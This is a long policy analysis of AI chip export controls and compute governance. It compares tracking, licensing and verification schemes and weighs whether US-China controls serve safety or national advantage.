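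Some supporters of the controls say they make cooperation more likely, because China would have little reason to accept a mutual pause if it already had the chips to win a race. This argument holds only if American officials are willing to trade the controls for a pause. When they approved sales of the H20 chip to China, they asked for a share of the proceeds instead. The controls may also lose bargaining value over time. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Wired-Gov, 2026), a republished commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that hardware restrictions alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby argues in an interview with The Wire China that the chip controls have already failed and that the United States should therefore seek a safety agreement, as it did with the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons.

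Cooperation can also create risks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that sharing safety technology might help Chinese organisations deploy AI faster and in more dangerous settings. It compares such technology to the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American policymakers hesitated to share them with Pakistan, fearing that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

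The controls have probably made cooperation harder without preventing it. The size of the effect is difficult to estimate, because nobody can observe the talks that would have taken place without the controls.

### Qian's objection and the published reply

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab makes a narrower version of the effects argument in *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*, which is about how the label affects relations between researchers. According to the published reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, she argues that export controls are not AI safety and that Americans who equate the two damage the cause of safety in China and elsewhere.

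Qian's examples include American researchers who described their export-control work to Chinese people, apparently expecting them to approve or even help. She asks why anyone would take that for granted from a Chinese person. She uses the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position. If "AI safety" comes to mean helping Washington contain China, a Chinese scientist who supports safety may look disloyal at home.

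This matters because China's consent to a worldwide limit would depend partly on such scientists. In *Bridge or Border*, Qian makes a related argument about science in general, warning that making scientists choose between the United States and China will leave the world less able to withstand shared threats.

The reply, written by someone who works on export controls, agrees with many of Qian's observations and all her advice to researchers, but disagrees about what follows from them. If wider access to powerful AI raises the risk of catastrophe, then controls that narrow access reduce that risk, whatever Chinese researchers think of them. The American researchers mistakenly assumed that everyone who wants fewer parties to control powerful AI also agrees on who those parties should be. The reply accepts that export controls create "winners and losers: those with chips and those without".

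It also disputes how much the controls prevent cooperation. Different institutions usually develop the controls and run the dialogues, so a Chinese company may distrust RAND and still talk to Concordia, an organisation that works on AI safety in China. Chinese companies and officials also have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. China already makes developers of public generative AI services pass tests covering 31 listed safety risks, according to Lawfare, although those tests assess content rather than the risk of losing control of a system.

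The reply is convincing on the narrow question of definition, since a measure that reduces risk can count as a safety measure even if the people it restricts resent it. But the reply rests on the assumption that fewer holders means less danger, which may be false if the controls make the remaining holders race harder. It also does little to answer Qian's practical worry about the label. An American researcher could believe that the controls reduce risk and still follow her advice to call them export controls when speaking to Chinese colleagues.

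The reply is closer to Qian's position than its title suggests. It argues that stopping Chinese companies from developing frontier models hampers engagement unnecessarily, because current models seem well below a dangerous level. It proposes restricting chip sales but giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous workloads. American policy has since moved in the opposite direction with the remote-access rule.

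### Countries without chips

A country may also lose influence because it has few advanced chips, whether or not anyone intended this. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, mapped where customers of six large American and Chinese cloud companies could rent AI chips in October 2023. They found 187 cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres, in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. They divided the world into three groups:

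- Compute North has chips suited to training AI models. In 2023 this meant Nvidia's A100 or H100, which cloud companies offered in 17 of the 39 countries.
- Compute South has older chips, better suited to running finished models. Thirteen countries had only the V100, from 2017.
- Compute Deserts have no AI chips for rent at all. These included the other nine countries in the census and every country without a cloud region, which is most of the world.

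Sorting the 39 countries by the Diffusion Framework's tiers shows how closely the two maps agree:

| Chips for rent in October 2023 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to training | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Older chips only | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Cloud regions without AI chips | 4 | 5 | 0 |

All the Compute South countries except Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, were in Tier 2. The framework would therefore have put an American cap on imports in many places that were already behind.

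It would not have created the gap, though. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that export controls may explain China's shortage of the best chips but can't explain why so many other countries also had old chips. They suggest that new chips spread first through Nvidia's strongest markets, and that early demand and economies of scale then keep investment where it started. Their census is limited because it records which chips a region offers but not how many, and leaves out private clusters and Google's own processors.

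Location matters because a government can most easily enforce its rules on computers in its own territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that compute governance could therefore help states that have no other hold over AI developers. Brazil cannot easily regulate a company in California, but it can set conditions for a data centre in São Paulo. The strongest form of the distributive claim is that a cap set in Washington would limit this power, leaving Brazil with less computing at home to regulate and more reliant on American rules for the rest.

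A domestic data centre may give a government less control than it seems to. In a later paper, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide "compute sovereignty" into three levels: where the data centre is, which country's company owns it, and which country's company supplies the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that their newer census of nine cloud companies found 132 regions with AI chips, in 33 countries. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a region, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

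Twenty-six of those regions, about 20%, were in the United States. But American companies ran 87 regions, or 66%, while Chinese companies ran 39 and European companies ran six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Most of the chips came from Nvidia. A European government might therefore have a data centre on its own soil that an American company owns and American suppliers equip.

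*LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of research on the harms of language models, reports that social scientists call this dependence "digital colonialism", in which training data flows from poorer countries to richer ones and poorer countries then pay high prices to rent computing power. The comparison may overstate the case, since a country can refuse a cloud contract much more easily than it could refuse colonial rule, but the dependence is real. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that rules without any computing power behind them can be ignored when they matter most, and recommends that countries other than the United States and China pool enough capacity to have a fallback.

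Being an ally offers only limited protection. BIS's June 2026 order cut Canadians off from Anthropic's newest models, although Canada was in the framework's top tier. In *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) highlighted the complaint that chips could meanwhile still reach China through loopholes. The order alarmed foreign governments, according to Hendrix in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, thinks the resulting doubts about American reliability are justified.

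However, American control is incomplete. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that Chinese companies now lead in open models, which anyone can download and run on their own servers. Even major American companies use them. A country with modest computing power can therefore use a Chinese model instead of depending on an American developer, although it still needs chips to run it.

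### The case for American control

In a late-2024 essay, Amodei proposed that "a coalition of democracies" should seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its own supply chain, expand quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that supported its strategy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal.

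Amodei openly defends military superiority as the way to a good outcome, so critics don't need to uncover a hidden wish for dominance. His case depends on the judgement that an autocracy with the most powerful AI would be a catastrophe even if the technology worked as intended. Many people who dislike American power would share some of that worry. But he is asking other countries to trust a coalition too strong for them to restrain, which would offer them the benefits of AI without an equal say in how to use it.

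Amodei has not always stressed this side of the problem. Triolo quotes him warning in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm" for safety disasters. The two positions are compatible if racing is dangerous but losing is worse. However, believing that losing is worse makes it harder to act on the dangers of racing.

Jones (2026) summarises a more recent Anthropic document, known as "2028", which called for tighter export controls on compute, action against distillation attacks (training a rival model on an American model's outputs), and support for exports of American AI. All three would help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors. The document also relied on a US government evaluation to claim that American models are safer than Chinese ones. Jones thinks that finding is broadly right but says it depends partly on how the testers deployed the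 models and which American models they chose.

Companies that want public money, lighter regulation or protection from foreign rivals gain from the message that America must win an AI race, whether or not they believe it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that America "must win the AI war".

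American officials and companies do not all want the same kind of control. The Carnegie Endowment's account of the debate in late 2024 describes three camps:

- Supporters of control want to keep the most advanced chips and models within a small group of allies. Some expect dramatic breakthroughs within years. Others fear that more countries at the frontier would turn a two-way race into a race among several, with less time for anyone to test.
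- Supporters of diffusion, including much of the technology industry, want to sell American technology widely before China can establish itself. They tend to expect AI to change economies over decades.
- Supporters of leverage would sell chips in return for promises, negotiated country by country.

Safety is only one of the reasons people support controls, and supporters of diffusion also want American dominance, through market share.

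Proposals to use chip sales as leverage best illustrate the critics' concern, because the same leverage can serve goals other than safety. Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, would ask buyers to report AI incidents, protect model weights and track chips, and would limit the conditions to preventing global catastrophes. But the Carnegie Endowment lists what a less scrupulous negotiator could demand for the same chips, such as votes at the United Nations, military bases or distance from Huawei. The Emirati company G42 reportedly removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft got the licences for their joint project.

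### What the motives prove

Even proof that American officials wanted dominance would not show that their controls fail to reduce risk. A senator who cares only about beating China might still vote for a rule that keeps chips from a reckless developer. To show that a control fails as a safety measure, critics need evidence that it speeds up the race, drives developers towards less careful suppliers, or prevents an agreement that would have reduced risk more.

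Even a real safety benefit would not by itself justify restricting chips to a few countries. Suppose, for illustration, that the restriction cut the chance of a global catastrophe from 10% to 8%. Everyone would share that benefit, but only the excluded countries would have fewer chips and no vote on the rules. They could fairly ask whether a limit that applied to everyone would also have reduced the risk to 8%. If so, the unequal rule added no safety beyond what an equal one would have provided. Otherwise, there is a case for the unequal rule, but also for compensating the excluded countries and giving them a share in the decisions.

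Critics sometimes overlook that a fairer distribution of AI can be more dangerous than an unfair one. Triolo, for example, would like the whole industry to publish its model weights. This would spread power more evenly, but a dangerous model could never be recalled once its weights were public, so it is a poor answer to the misuse that he says compute governance was originally meant to address.

Motives still matter for predicting what a government will do with a tool once it has it. Choices where safety and national advantage point in different directions are better evidence of those motives than what officials say:

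| Choice | If safety is the aim | If advantage is the aim | What American officials have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules at home | Comparable duties for domestic developers | Limits only on foreigners | Biden required reports on large training runs; Trump revoked the order |
| Price of relaxing a control | Verification or safety commitments | Money or trade concessions | 15% of the proceeds from H20 sales |
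| Way out for restricted countries | Published safety conditions open to all | Political alignment | The Diffusion Framework offered Tier 2 a mixture of both, and Tier 3 neither |
| Reasons for ending a control | A finding that the risk is low or covered elsewhere | Commerce or diplomacy | BIS cited innovation and relations with other countries |

The Biden administration combined export controls with a reporting duty on American developers, as one would expect if it took the danger seriously, although the duty was much milder than the controls. The Trump administration removed the duty but kept most of the restrictions on China, and later sold exceptions to them. These choices are hard to reconcile with safety as the main aim, at least before the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos in 2026.

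Companies can be judged the same way. Anthropic's support for controls on Chinese competitors is poor evidence of its sincerity because the controls benefit Anthropic. Its promise to admit outside evaluators is better evidence, since it exposes the company to criticism and possibly delay. The strongest evidence would be support for a limit on its own training runs that it could not later escape.

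Critics of the controls can have commercial interests too. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* argues that controls meant for a few critical technologies have spread across much of the semiconductor industry. Triolo is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy that advises international businesses, some of which may lose sales because of the controls. Having a commercial interest does not make Triolo wrong or Anthropic's warnings false.

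Internal records could help show how officials chose the Diffusion Framework's limit of about 50,000 H100s per country. If they based it on how much computing a dangerous model would need, the records should contain an estimate of that danger and a reason for allowing approved companies six times as many. If they based it on the share of the world's computing they wanted to keep in the United States and partner countries, the records should contain market forecasts instead.

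## How the purpose changes the features, the supporters and the chance of reuse

Officials' motives are hard to establish, but a scheme's terms are usually public, and they limit what anyone can later do with it. The table compares eight schemes by the chips they cover, what they check, who controls them, who can examine the design and what triggers enforcement.

| Scheme | Chips covered | What it checks or blocks | Who holds keys and data | Who can check the design | What triggers enforcement |
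|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's inspections | Large owners' chips in every participating state | Training, through fingerprints of weights | Developer keeps the weights; inspectors collect fingerprints | Every participating state | A training run that breaks an agreed rule |
| CNAS's security module | Data-centre chips, exports first | Firmware and a current licence | Manufacturer or US regulator | Researchers, through prizes for finding flaws | Old firmware or a missing licence |
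| AI Diffusion Framework | Chips sent abroad | Number of chips per country | US government | No chip feature to check | A sale above a cap without approval |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Exported chips | Diversion to a forbidden country | Exporter and Commerce Department | No right for foreign states | Evidence that a chip has gone missing |
| Fleet Intelligence | Foreign neoclouds' chips | Identity, location and operating data | Nvidia, for BIS audits | Anyone can read the agent's code, but not the chip's circuits | No penalty announced |
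| FLI's licence | Large clusters for the riskiest models, at home and abroad | Location and a current licence | BIS | Not specified | A failed renewal or a chip outside its permitted area |
| FlexHEG under joint control | New AI chips in every participating state | Operations, FLOP and test results | Several states together | Every participating state | A forbidden computation, or tampering |
| MIRI treaty draft | Clusters above 16 H100s in every member state | Where chips are and whether they are training | A council led by the US and China | Mostly ordinary chips, watched by joint inspectors | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or an undeclared cluster |

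The H20 dispute is left out because the chip was not part of any announced scheme. China objected to tracking and shutdown by a foreign party, so the dispute is mainly about who holds the keys.

When enforcement depends on a chip's location or buyer, one government, or a company that answers to it, usually holds the keys, and the rule exempts that government's own territory. Schemes triggered by a training run usually cover every party and give each some way to check the scheme. FLI's licence is an exception because it would cover chips in the United States, but only BIS would hold the keys. It could therefore bind American developers without reassuring the Chinese government.

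The AI Diffusion Framework looks like an export scheme in every column, although Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review, traces it to the compute-governance argument. People worried about safety can inspire a scheme that has no way to limit a dangerous training run at home.

### What each purpose has to establish

To enforce an export control, officials need to know which chip is replying and whether it is still where the buyer said it would be. The US government can hold the keys itself or leave them with Nvidia, because nobody else needs to trust the result. It can also tolerate some cheating, and other methods can catch some of what the check misses. For example, Nvidia will visit customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

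In an agreement to limit training, each government has to prove its own compliance and check the other's. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a modest version, in which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other side monitor it. This would give warning of large runs without capping them. Even so, the monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what traffic passes between them and something about the work itself.

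Much of that information would be useful to a spy. A rival could learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, which data centres support its military and how a leading developer organises its research. Daley thinks better analysis makes the problem harder, because software that spots a forbidden run can also extract more secrets from the same records, including old records that someone has kept. A government that fears this will hand over less data. The other side then becomes less certain and asks for more access.

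The two governments also have to agree on how much doubt about compliance to accept. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year as part of a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspectors. An export control avoids this negotiation because one government decides how much smuggling to tolerate.

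### How each feature would have to change

A location check works well for enforcing export controls but poorly for enforcing training limits, because it doesn't show what a chip is computing. It could also help keep a treaty's register of chips up to date if it covered American data centres too and each side could run its own servers to ping the chips. But, as CSIS points out, many secure sites have no outside connection, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply proves little. Scher and Thiergart consider the extraction of a chip's private key the main security problem. A state laboratory that managed it could use the chip elsewhere while an ordinary computer at the declared site answered the pings.

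O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location checks could eventually support agreements that reserve advanced chips for those who follow standards of responsible AI development. The checks would help show that the chips had stayed with an approved developer, but someone would still have to find out whether the developer was following the standards.

Offline licensing is the easiest feature to redirect to another purpose, because the circuit works the same way whatever the issuer's reason for refusing the next licence. For an export control, the issuer needs to know only who has the chip and where it is, and a licence can last for months. For a training cap, the issuer needs evidence about what the chip is being used for, and each licence must allow too little computation to finish a forbidden run before the next renewal. A rival state would also want a share of the signing power and a minimum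 amount of computing that nobody could withhold.

Metering mainly serves safety limits. Ansari compares three designs for it. The counters already in the H100 are the cheapest and might be good enough for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate. A separate processor in a sealed enclosure, as in FlexHEG, would give a distrustful partner more assurance, but it is a single point of failure and might slow the chip. Security blocks scattered across the chip avoid that single point of failure, but each block is physically exposed.

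A meter could also help enforce export controls. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests using one to detect prohibited uses of exported chips. But the remote-access rule depends on who the customer is, which a count of operations doesn't show, so officials would have to match the count with the cloud company's records.

Nvidia slowed the links between chips in the A800 and H800 for export control, a crude limit on networking that officials could check once, before the sale. A limit on training has to apply in every country and restrict how many chips can work together, and inspectors have to keep checking that owners have not rewired them. Restrictions inside each building may also fail. Scher and Thiergart warn that, as distributed training improves, several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together.

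Remote disabling is a penalty that can't detect violations itself, so its purpose depends on what the authority already knows. O'Gara and colleagues describe combining it with location checks to deactivate chips that turn up in a banned country. That combination might persuade officials not to extend export controls to the countries that smugglers pass through. To stop a dangerous training run, the authority would instead need a report from a meter or an inspector before training finished. Buyers have more to fear from remote disabling than from any other feature, because their chips stop even if the stated reason is false.

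Gomes (2026), writing from Brazil in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, matches features to purposes in much the same way. For models whose weights anyone can download, he proposes geofencing and on-chip export checks to counter sanctions evasion. He proposes signed logs of training runs and caps on unattested computation to counter the removal of a model's safeguards.

### Who supports tracking and who supports limits

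People who disagree about regulating AI at home can still support tracking chips abroad. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the opening statements at the hearing of 3 December. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, wanted to preserve American "sovereignty and dominance for generations to come". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for this in the next Congress. But she added that, whatever people thought about regulating AI, she had not met any American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. She and Scott can therefore vote for the same chip-tracking bill, though a bill to limit AI training in the United States would probably divide them.

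Huang's testimony gave them another reason to support tracking. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he admitted that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. He said it happened somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer" and blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow.

Other supporters have made arguments that apply only to foreign buyers. FDD Action endorsed the Chip Security Act to strengthen export controls. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wanted a "trust but verify" approach to keep chips from being diverted to China. Neither argument implies a position on what American companies may train. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also limited its 2025 chip recommendations to exports,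 although its parent organisation worries about human extinction. This does not show that it opposes domestic limits, since it may have asked only for what it thought the White House would accept.

Groups that want to halt frontier development also tend to want shared control. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the council can act only when the United States and China agree. These groups also depend less on chip features. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents secure chips as the high-tech way to track computing and visits by inspectors as a low-tech way that could start almost immediately. MIRI's researchers distrust purely national control, but they still support national measures and want the US government to start tracking chips now.

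Gomes also supports shared control, but his concern is that rules set by a few rich countries could make other countries more dependent on them. He therefore wants a multilateral body comparable to the IAEA to oversee chip-level attestation. He does not call for a pause, and he likes attestation partly because it might let poorer countries keep using open models under supervision.

The chip industry's position has moved. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and another trade group, TechNet, called the proposed tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026 the association still called tracking potentially infeasible. Yet Bill Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing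 and Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its own tracking tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

Access to chips and markets probably explains part of the change. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region must enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to scarce chips. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook proposes a similar bargain for exporters, in which the US government would let them export chips up to an existing limit of 1,700 only if some of those chips had a new "High Security" certificate. CSIS prefers voluntary checks, with easier access to American technology for buyers who accept them.

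But pressure from Congress explains the timing at least as well. In the same announcement, Nvidia said it had confidence in Congress to limit which chips could go to countries of concern and how many, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. A company trying only to increase its exports would have been unlikely to volunteer that.

Chipmakers have no comparable reason to support a domestic limit, because capping American clusters would reduce their sales. Even their support for tracking depends on the export controls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips. If a future administration allowed most sales, few people in Washington would still need the tracking, but an agreement on training would require a register of chip locations.

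### First step or lost trust

Supporters of an early start say that export tracking will pay for secure hardware, build a register of chips and put useful features into millions of machines before a safety agreement needs them. IAPS says location verification could unlock further governance mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware takes so long to design and produce that research can't wait until the risks are clear. Scher and Thiergart likewise include the tracking of chips and their supply chain among the jobs that governments must begin early.

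Researchers have demonstrated timed location checks on H100s using ordinary Google cloud servers. James Petrie, now at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents show its processors already contain the necessary key. This shows that location checks can be built, but not that anyone would later extend them to training.

The claim about funding is the weakest. CSIS gives a cost of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers. This low cost makes the check easy to adopt, but also means that it funds very little secure hardware. FlexHEG's designers want $10 million to $100 million for development alone. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act also accepts audits and company statements, so an exporter could comply without spending anything on the chip.

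Registers would carry over better, although an American export register would leave out the chips in the United States.

It is doubtful that the features would still be in the right chips. The US government approved H200 sales partly in the hope that Chinese companies would keep using American designs. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the sales help Chinese developers in the short term but do not appear to have changed China's drive to build its own AI hardware and software. If that drive continues, features in Nvidia's chips will cover a shrinking part of China's computing, and an agreement would need similar features in Huawei's chips.

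The opposing argument is that American control of these features will make other countries distrust the hardware, so a later request to use it for safety will fail. CSIS bases its warning on precedents such as the Clipper chip. When the US government promoted the chip in the 1990s, European and Asian companies sold alternatives by promoting their privacy, and American companies lost business. CSIS sees the F-35 and H20 disputes as more recent signs of the same problem.

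Lawfare gives some newer evidence from the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. Afterwards, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". The US government reversed the order, but Lawfare expects the lost trust to be hard to repair.

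All of these precedents involve a government back door, a suspected shutdown feature, dependence on foreign software or an actual loss of access. In none of them did a buyer give up American chips because of a timed location check. So they are strong evidence against remote disabling and against licences that depend on a single American key, but much weaker evidence against location verification. Buyers may not make that distinction, though. The Chinese regulator put tracking and shutdown in the same complaint, and Transformer reports that Nvidia also sees them as one problem, because both can make it lose the trust of foreign customers.

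American policy has given foreign buyers little reason to distinguish safety from geopolitical control. According to Chatham House's commentary on export controls, the Biden and Trump administrations both treated advanced chips as a geopolitical asset to restrict or bargain with. Neither administration used the controls to propose a mutual limit on AI training, which would need trust as well as leverage.

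The damage to trust is easier to measure than either side's writing suggests. Nvidia now requires tracking of foreign neoclouds but apparently not of foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. If the neoclouds start ordering more from Huawei or other suppliers and the companies buying for their own use don't, that will be much stronger evidence for the warning about lost trust than the Clipper chip is.

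### Turning a location register into a check on training

To see how much work an early start would save, suppose 100,000 H100s sit in ten foreign data centres, 10,000 in each, and every chip gives a valid location reply each day. Suppose the United States and China then agree to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Scher and Thiergart would first locate the chips, then exclude sites that cannot support a large run, and finally verify that the remaining sites are not carrying one out. The register locates these chips, but it only partly helps inspectors decide which sites to exclude. At the speed used in the earlier treaty calculations, one of these sites would need 290 days to break the cap, so inspectors might be tempted to exclude it, but all ten working together would need 29 days. Location replies do not show whether the sites are linked, so inspectors would also need network records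 or devices on the cables.

For the last task, inspectors need to know what the chips have been doing, but the register gives their total capacity and not the jobs they ran. Over 90 days the fleet can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a forbidden run would use at least 32% of its capacity. To rule one out, the owners would have to declare their jobs, and inspectors would have to confirm that other work or idle time accounted for more than 68%.

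Checking the declarations might be fairly cheap. Divide the 90 days of computing into 1,000 equal pieces, and suppose that 32% of them have false descriptions because they belong to the forbidden run. If inspectors choose ten pieces at random and repeat the work, the chance that they miss every false one is

(1 − 0.32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.02.

Ten pieces are 1% of the work, or 90,000 chip-days. 1,000 H100s could repeat them in 90 days. This assumes that repeating a piece always exposes a false description, which is the least finished part of Shavit's scheme. The 1,000 chips would also have to be in a data centre that both governments trusted with developers' code and data.

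A check every 90 days would be too slow anyway, because the linked fleet can finish the run in 29 days. With weekly checks, the fleet could reach only about a quarter of the cap between visits, leaving time to object.

China would still have no reason to accept the result. The example covers only chips outside the United States, although at least three-fifths of frontier computing takes place inside the country, and Nvidia or the US government would control the servers that collected the replies. For China to accept it, the two governments would have to register American chips, share control of the checks and search for undeclared chips.

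In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they outline would need special verification hardware in data centres as well as the mutually trusted facility. Their estimate is deliberately cautious, assuming that distributed training will work well and that algorithms may improve quickly. Scher and Thiergart think that one version of FlexHEG could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. On either estimate, a working location register would save only a small part of the total effort.

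### Designs that might serve both purposes

FlexHEG is the most developed attempt to serve both purposes with shared keys. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* stresses that states could reprogram it. The same device might therefore check an exported chip's location this year and enforce a training cap later.

Shared control could start more simply, with an American server and a Chinese server each timing the same chip's reply. Each government would rely on its own measurement and the security of the chip's key, without having to trust the other's server. The two governments would have to let each other place servers near the data centres and make sure that nobody had moved them, but this is a much smaller concession than letting inspectors read training code. Even at the top of its cost range, $12.5 million a year for each government, the server network would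 be affordable.

Open firmware would let an owner see what the chip sends, but the owner also needs to know what happens to the data afterwards. Daley wants the inspected party to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Fleet Intelligence, which sends its readings to Nvidia's cloud, doesn't allow this verification. A version for both purposes could send out only the signed location reply, keep the power and workload readings on site, and give both governments a record of every request. Daley says no one has proven that any such separation would hold against a hostile state, which can combine even a narrow report with satellite images and other intelligence.

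Tracking chips in the United States under the same rules is probably the easiest of these changes technically, because large American cloud companies already know where their chips are. It is probably also the hardest politically, because Congress would have to require those companies to report the locations. Even a shared list of each country's largest data centres would help show whether China objects to all tracking or only to tracking by a rival that exempts itself.

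Other countries might also gain from such a system. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that an internationally accepted way to verify developers' claims could make it easier to share AI technology around the world. That would give a country like Brazil a better reason to accept monitored chips than helping the United States catch smugglers would.

Engineers from both countries could begin testing these designs before their governments agree on any limit. There is a precedent in nuclear verification, where the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI, perhaps unofficial at first, to find out what each method detects and what secrets it leaks. These tests would have to produce results much faster than the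 nuclear ones did, because the chips and training methods being tested would be out of date within a few years.
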